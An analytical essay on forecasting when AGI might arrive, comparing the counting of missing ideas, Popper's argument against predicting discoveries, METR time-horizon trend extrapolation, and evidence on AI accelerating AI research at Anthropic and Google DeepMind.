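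The later change, from about 2030 to 2028 or 2029, seems to come from a faster rate. At Stanford he attributed his confidence to several technologies coming together, "not any one thing", and especially to agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), on the October forecast, still lists the problems he named in April. If he had kept the same count throughout, moving from the midpoint of his first range (7.5 years) to the midpoint of his last (2.5 years) would mean he thinks the rate has tripled.

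However, he probably never derived the date from the count. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said in another April interview that his assessment had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. That forecast is older than AlphaGo and the transformer, so nobody could have reached it by subtracting known breakthroughs from a total. He also told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he had chosen some of his "provocative" terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists prepare sooner. He was talking about his wording, not his dates, but this is still a reason not to read his public statements as pure forecasts.

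### Carmack's handful and Legg's minimal AGI

John Carmack, the programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave a larger count in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, before ChatGPT existed. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He expected the program for AGI to need tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write. The following year he supported this with an argument close to Deutsch's. He pointed out that a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte, and guessed that the part describing the brain takes about 40 megabytes. His argument also covers what apes already have, because he started from the whole genome rather than the difference between humans and apes.

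If researchers must find five insights one after another, they need to find one about every two years to have an even chance of finding them all within ten. The prospects improve if different groups can look for all five at once. If each idea takes a decade on average to find and the searches are independent, the average wait for the last of the five is about 23 years, compared with 50 years if each search can begin only after the previous one succeeds. A forecaster who counts missing ideas therefore also needs to say whether people can look for them separately. Some ideas may depend on others. For example, it may be impossible to recognise the right way to combine memory with planning until somebody has good versions of both.

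Legg bases his forecast on the growth of computing power and data, not on a count of missing ideas. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports that he published it, a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, on his blog in 2011. Ten years earlier he had read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that both would grow exponentially for decades. His date could stay the same for 15 years because he was waiting for computers to reach a certain size. A forecaster waiting for a random discovery has to push the date back each year that nothing happens.

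Legg expects "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test. The system would first have to pass a large set of such tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then spend months looking for an ordinary task it fails at, and the system would pass only if they found none. Full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

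In September 2026 Legg said that it was premature to declare AGI achieved and that he was still comfortable with 50 per cent, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and his earlier interval still held, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis expects something like full AGI in 2028 or 2029, so the two founders agree less than their similar dates suggest.

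Deutsch would not accept Legg's division, because he traces everyday thinking and great theories to the same ability. He thinks a machine that truly did everything most people do would already incorporate the missing idea. If he is right, a machine that passed Legg's test would either incorporate that idea or have passed because the test failed to measure that ability.

### Those who expect a longer wait

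In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was not about dates, though people often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who expected a new idea within a year should have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait a century. Hassabis leaned towards the view of the 76 per cent in January 2026, while running a company that was, by his own account, one of the closest to AGI. The phrase "current approaches" was also vague. Training models to reason had become prominent only a few months before the survey, and respondents could have counted it either as a current approach or as the kind of addition they thought necessary.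 The survey reached few people inside the companies that were developing the method. It is good evidence that most researchers then thought something was missing, but it is old by this field's standards, since the respondents had not seen AI settle famous open problems in mathematics.

Gary Marcus remains confident that the wait will be longer. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares Hassabis's January and May forecasts, and Marcus sides with the January one. He shares the demanding definition of AGI that Hassabis gave then, and expects nobody to meet it this decade. He is right that Hassabis moved his date a long way in four months without announcing that anyone had solved the problems on his list. But to conclude that AGI won't arrive before 2030 because something is missing, Marcus also needs to estimate how often missing ideas are found, and he doesn't. At one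 idea per decade, even if only two ideas were missing, the chance of finding both between his post in late May and the end of 2029 would have been about 5 per cent. At three per decade, it would have been about 29 per cent.

Steven Byrnes also expects AGI to need a new paradigm, for the same reasons he thinks intelligence has a simple core. Unlike most sceptics, he expects very little work to remain after the discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it might take no more than 30 person-years of research to build a system that outperforms humans in nearly every field. In terms of the model, almost the whole wait comes before the discovery. The measures observers usually follow would then change little until shortly before AGI arrived, and observers could infer little from a long period without progress towards Byrnes's kind of AI about how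 much longer it would last.

### Popper's argument against predicting discoveries

Deutsch declines to give a date for a more basic reason. He follows an argument that Popper set out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. What happens to people depends strongly on what they come to know.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict, by such methods, the parts of the future that depend on new knowledge.

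The second step needs the most support. Predicting a discovery in full requires stating what it is, and anyone who could do that would already have made it. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted that Einstein would explain gravity as the curvature of spacetime without having the main idea of the theory. Popper thought the same limit applied to calculating machines, because a machine can calculate its own future results only by producing them, and by then they are no longer in the future.

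AGI depends on new knowledge. Somebody has to find the missing idea, if there is one, and other discoveries, including ones nobody is now looking for, will affect the search. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy, which is claiming to know things that nobody can know yet. He observes that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, even as unlikely possibilities.

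This argument shows only that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, not that nobody can predict when one will occur. The US drug regulator approved between 37 and 59 new drugs each year from 2018 to 2024. Each approval depended on trial results that nobody had a few years earlier, yet anyone could have made a fair guess at the number without knowing which drugs would work. To make this kind of forecast, a forecaster needs a long record of similar events.

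Deutsch writes in the same book that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. His claim is reasonable. Physicists can give the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour because they have a theory on which the rate is constant. Nobody has such a theory for new ideas, so the λ in the waiting-time model only summarises the past, and a new way of doing research can make it useless for forecasting.

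Mathematics in 2026 is an example. Mathematicians had been settling less than one a year of the 100 problems in djbinder's count. At the start of the recent wave, someone using the steady-rate model would have expected less than half a problem to be settled in the next six months and considered even five practically impossible, but 32 were settled.

But people also use probabilities to decide what to do when they have no good theory. A government deciding this year whether to prepare for AGI acts as if the chance were high or low, whether or not it writes down a number. Popper's argument allows such a number, but it counts against presenting one as a scientific result and makes a narrow range such as two to three years hard to justify. It applies equally to confident predictions that AGI will not arrive this decade. Deutsch can say that he sees no sign of the idea, but by his own argument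 he cannot conclude that nobody will have it next month.

### Extending a measured trend

Other forecasters measure what AI can do and extrapolate the trend, rather than counting missing ideas. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software-related tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

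If the trend continued from the 27 hours that public models now manage on METR's newest tasks, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in less than ten months, a working year (2,000 hours) in just under two years, and a 40-year career in about three and a half. The forecast depends little on which of these counts as the human level. A career is 480 times as long as a month, but using it as the threshold instead delays the date by less than three years. In the waiting-time model, by contrast, assuming two missing ideas instead of one doubles the average wait.

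Anyone who extends a trend still assumes that whatever has kept the curve rising will continue to do so. Past progress on these tasks came partly from new methods, such as training models to reason, so extending the curve means expecting more methods of similar value at a similar pace. The curve cannot show whether some ability needs a different kind of idea.

METR's newer tests include work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation means noticing something about AI that needs measuring, which is close to what Deutsch means by choosing a problem. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models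 are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that even the software results overstate AI's abilities. Naam compares extensions of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how they use AI in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks at OpenAI that its models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Four months is a short period, and an 80 per cent standard is harder to meet than METR's usual 50. But slower growth on real work matters more for a forecast than a lower starting level, because it adds to the delay at every later step instead of delaying the date only once.

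### Whether AI can find the missing idea

All these forecasts change if AI speeds up the research. If researchers now find one important idea per decade and that rate doubles every year, they would find about one idea on average in the next three years. The chance of finding one missing idea in those three years would be about 64 per cent, and of finding two about 27 per cent. The chance of finding five within five years would be 46 per cent, compared with about one in 6,000 at a steady rate. If AI does speed up the discovery of ideas of this kind, that matters much more than exactly how many are missing.

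Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development by August. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people supervised the work. The share of research that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its work to AI and save little time if that quarter was easy.

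METR looked at the speed of progress more directly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. They warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

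Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the result surprised informed people. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

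Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. If the remaining work consists of deciding what is worth trying, faster programming will not shorten it.

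Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in October, although its models wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In the interview that The News International published on 29 November, however, Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called AI's help a major factor in its recent gains.

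The two statements could both be true. Improvements may be getting harder to find, so that a laboratory needs increasing help from AI to maintain the same pace. Or AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between the statements. But if Google DeepMind's measurements are right, even AI that writes most of a laboratory's code may not visibly speed up the laboratory's progress, which is a reason not to apply METR's estimate for one company to the whole field.

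In lectures given in November, Paul Christiano, who had argued for smooth progress in his exchange with Yudkowsky, predicted much faster gains within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it had already automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The comparison is a good one for the parts of AI research where ideas can be tested, much as a proof can be checked. For example, a researcher can train a new network design and measure how well it predicts text. AI has already found small improvements this way. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search, found a faster way of doing one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

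The comparison works less well for an idea whose benefit appears only at large scale, because every test would need an expensive training run. Thousands of agents proposing designs would have to share the same computers, so most designs would get only small trials, in which a good idea might look no better than a bad one. AI could still help by using small trials to predict which designs are worth testing at large scale.

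The prospects also depend on which ability is missing. If it is continual learning, agents can measure their progress by training a network on a series of tasks and checking whether it still remembers the early ones. They might then find a solution much as they have found proofs. If it is the ability to notice that something needs explaining, researchers would first have to find a way to score it. METR's staff had to read each evaluation that models designed for them to judge whether it was useful, and a search that needs this review after every attempt cannot run much faster than people can read.
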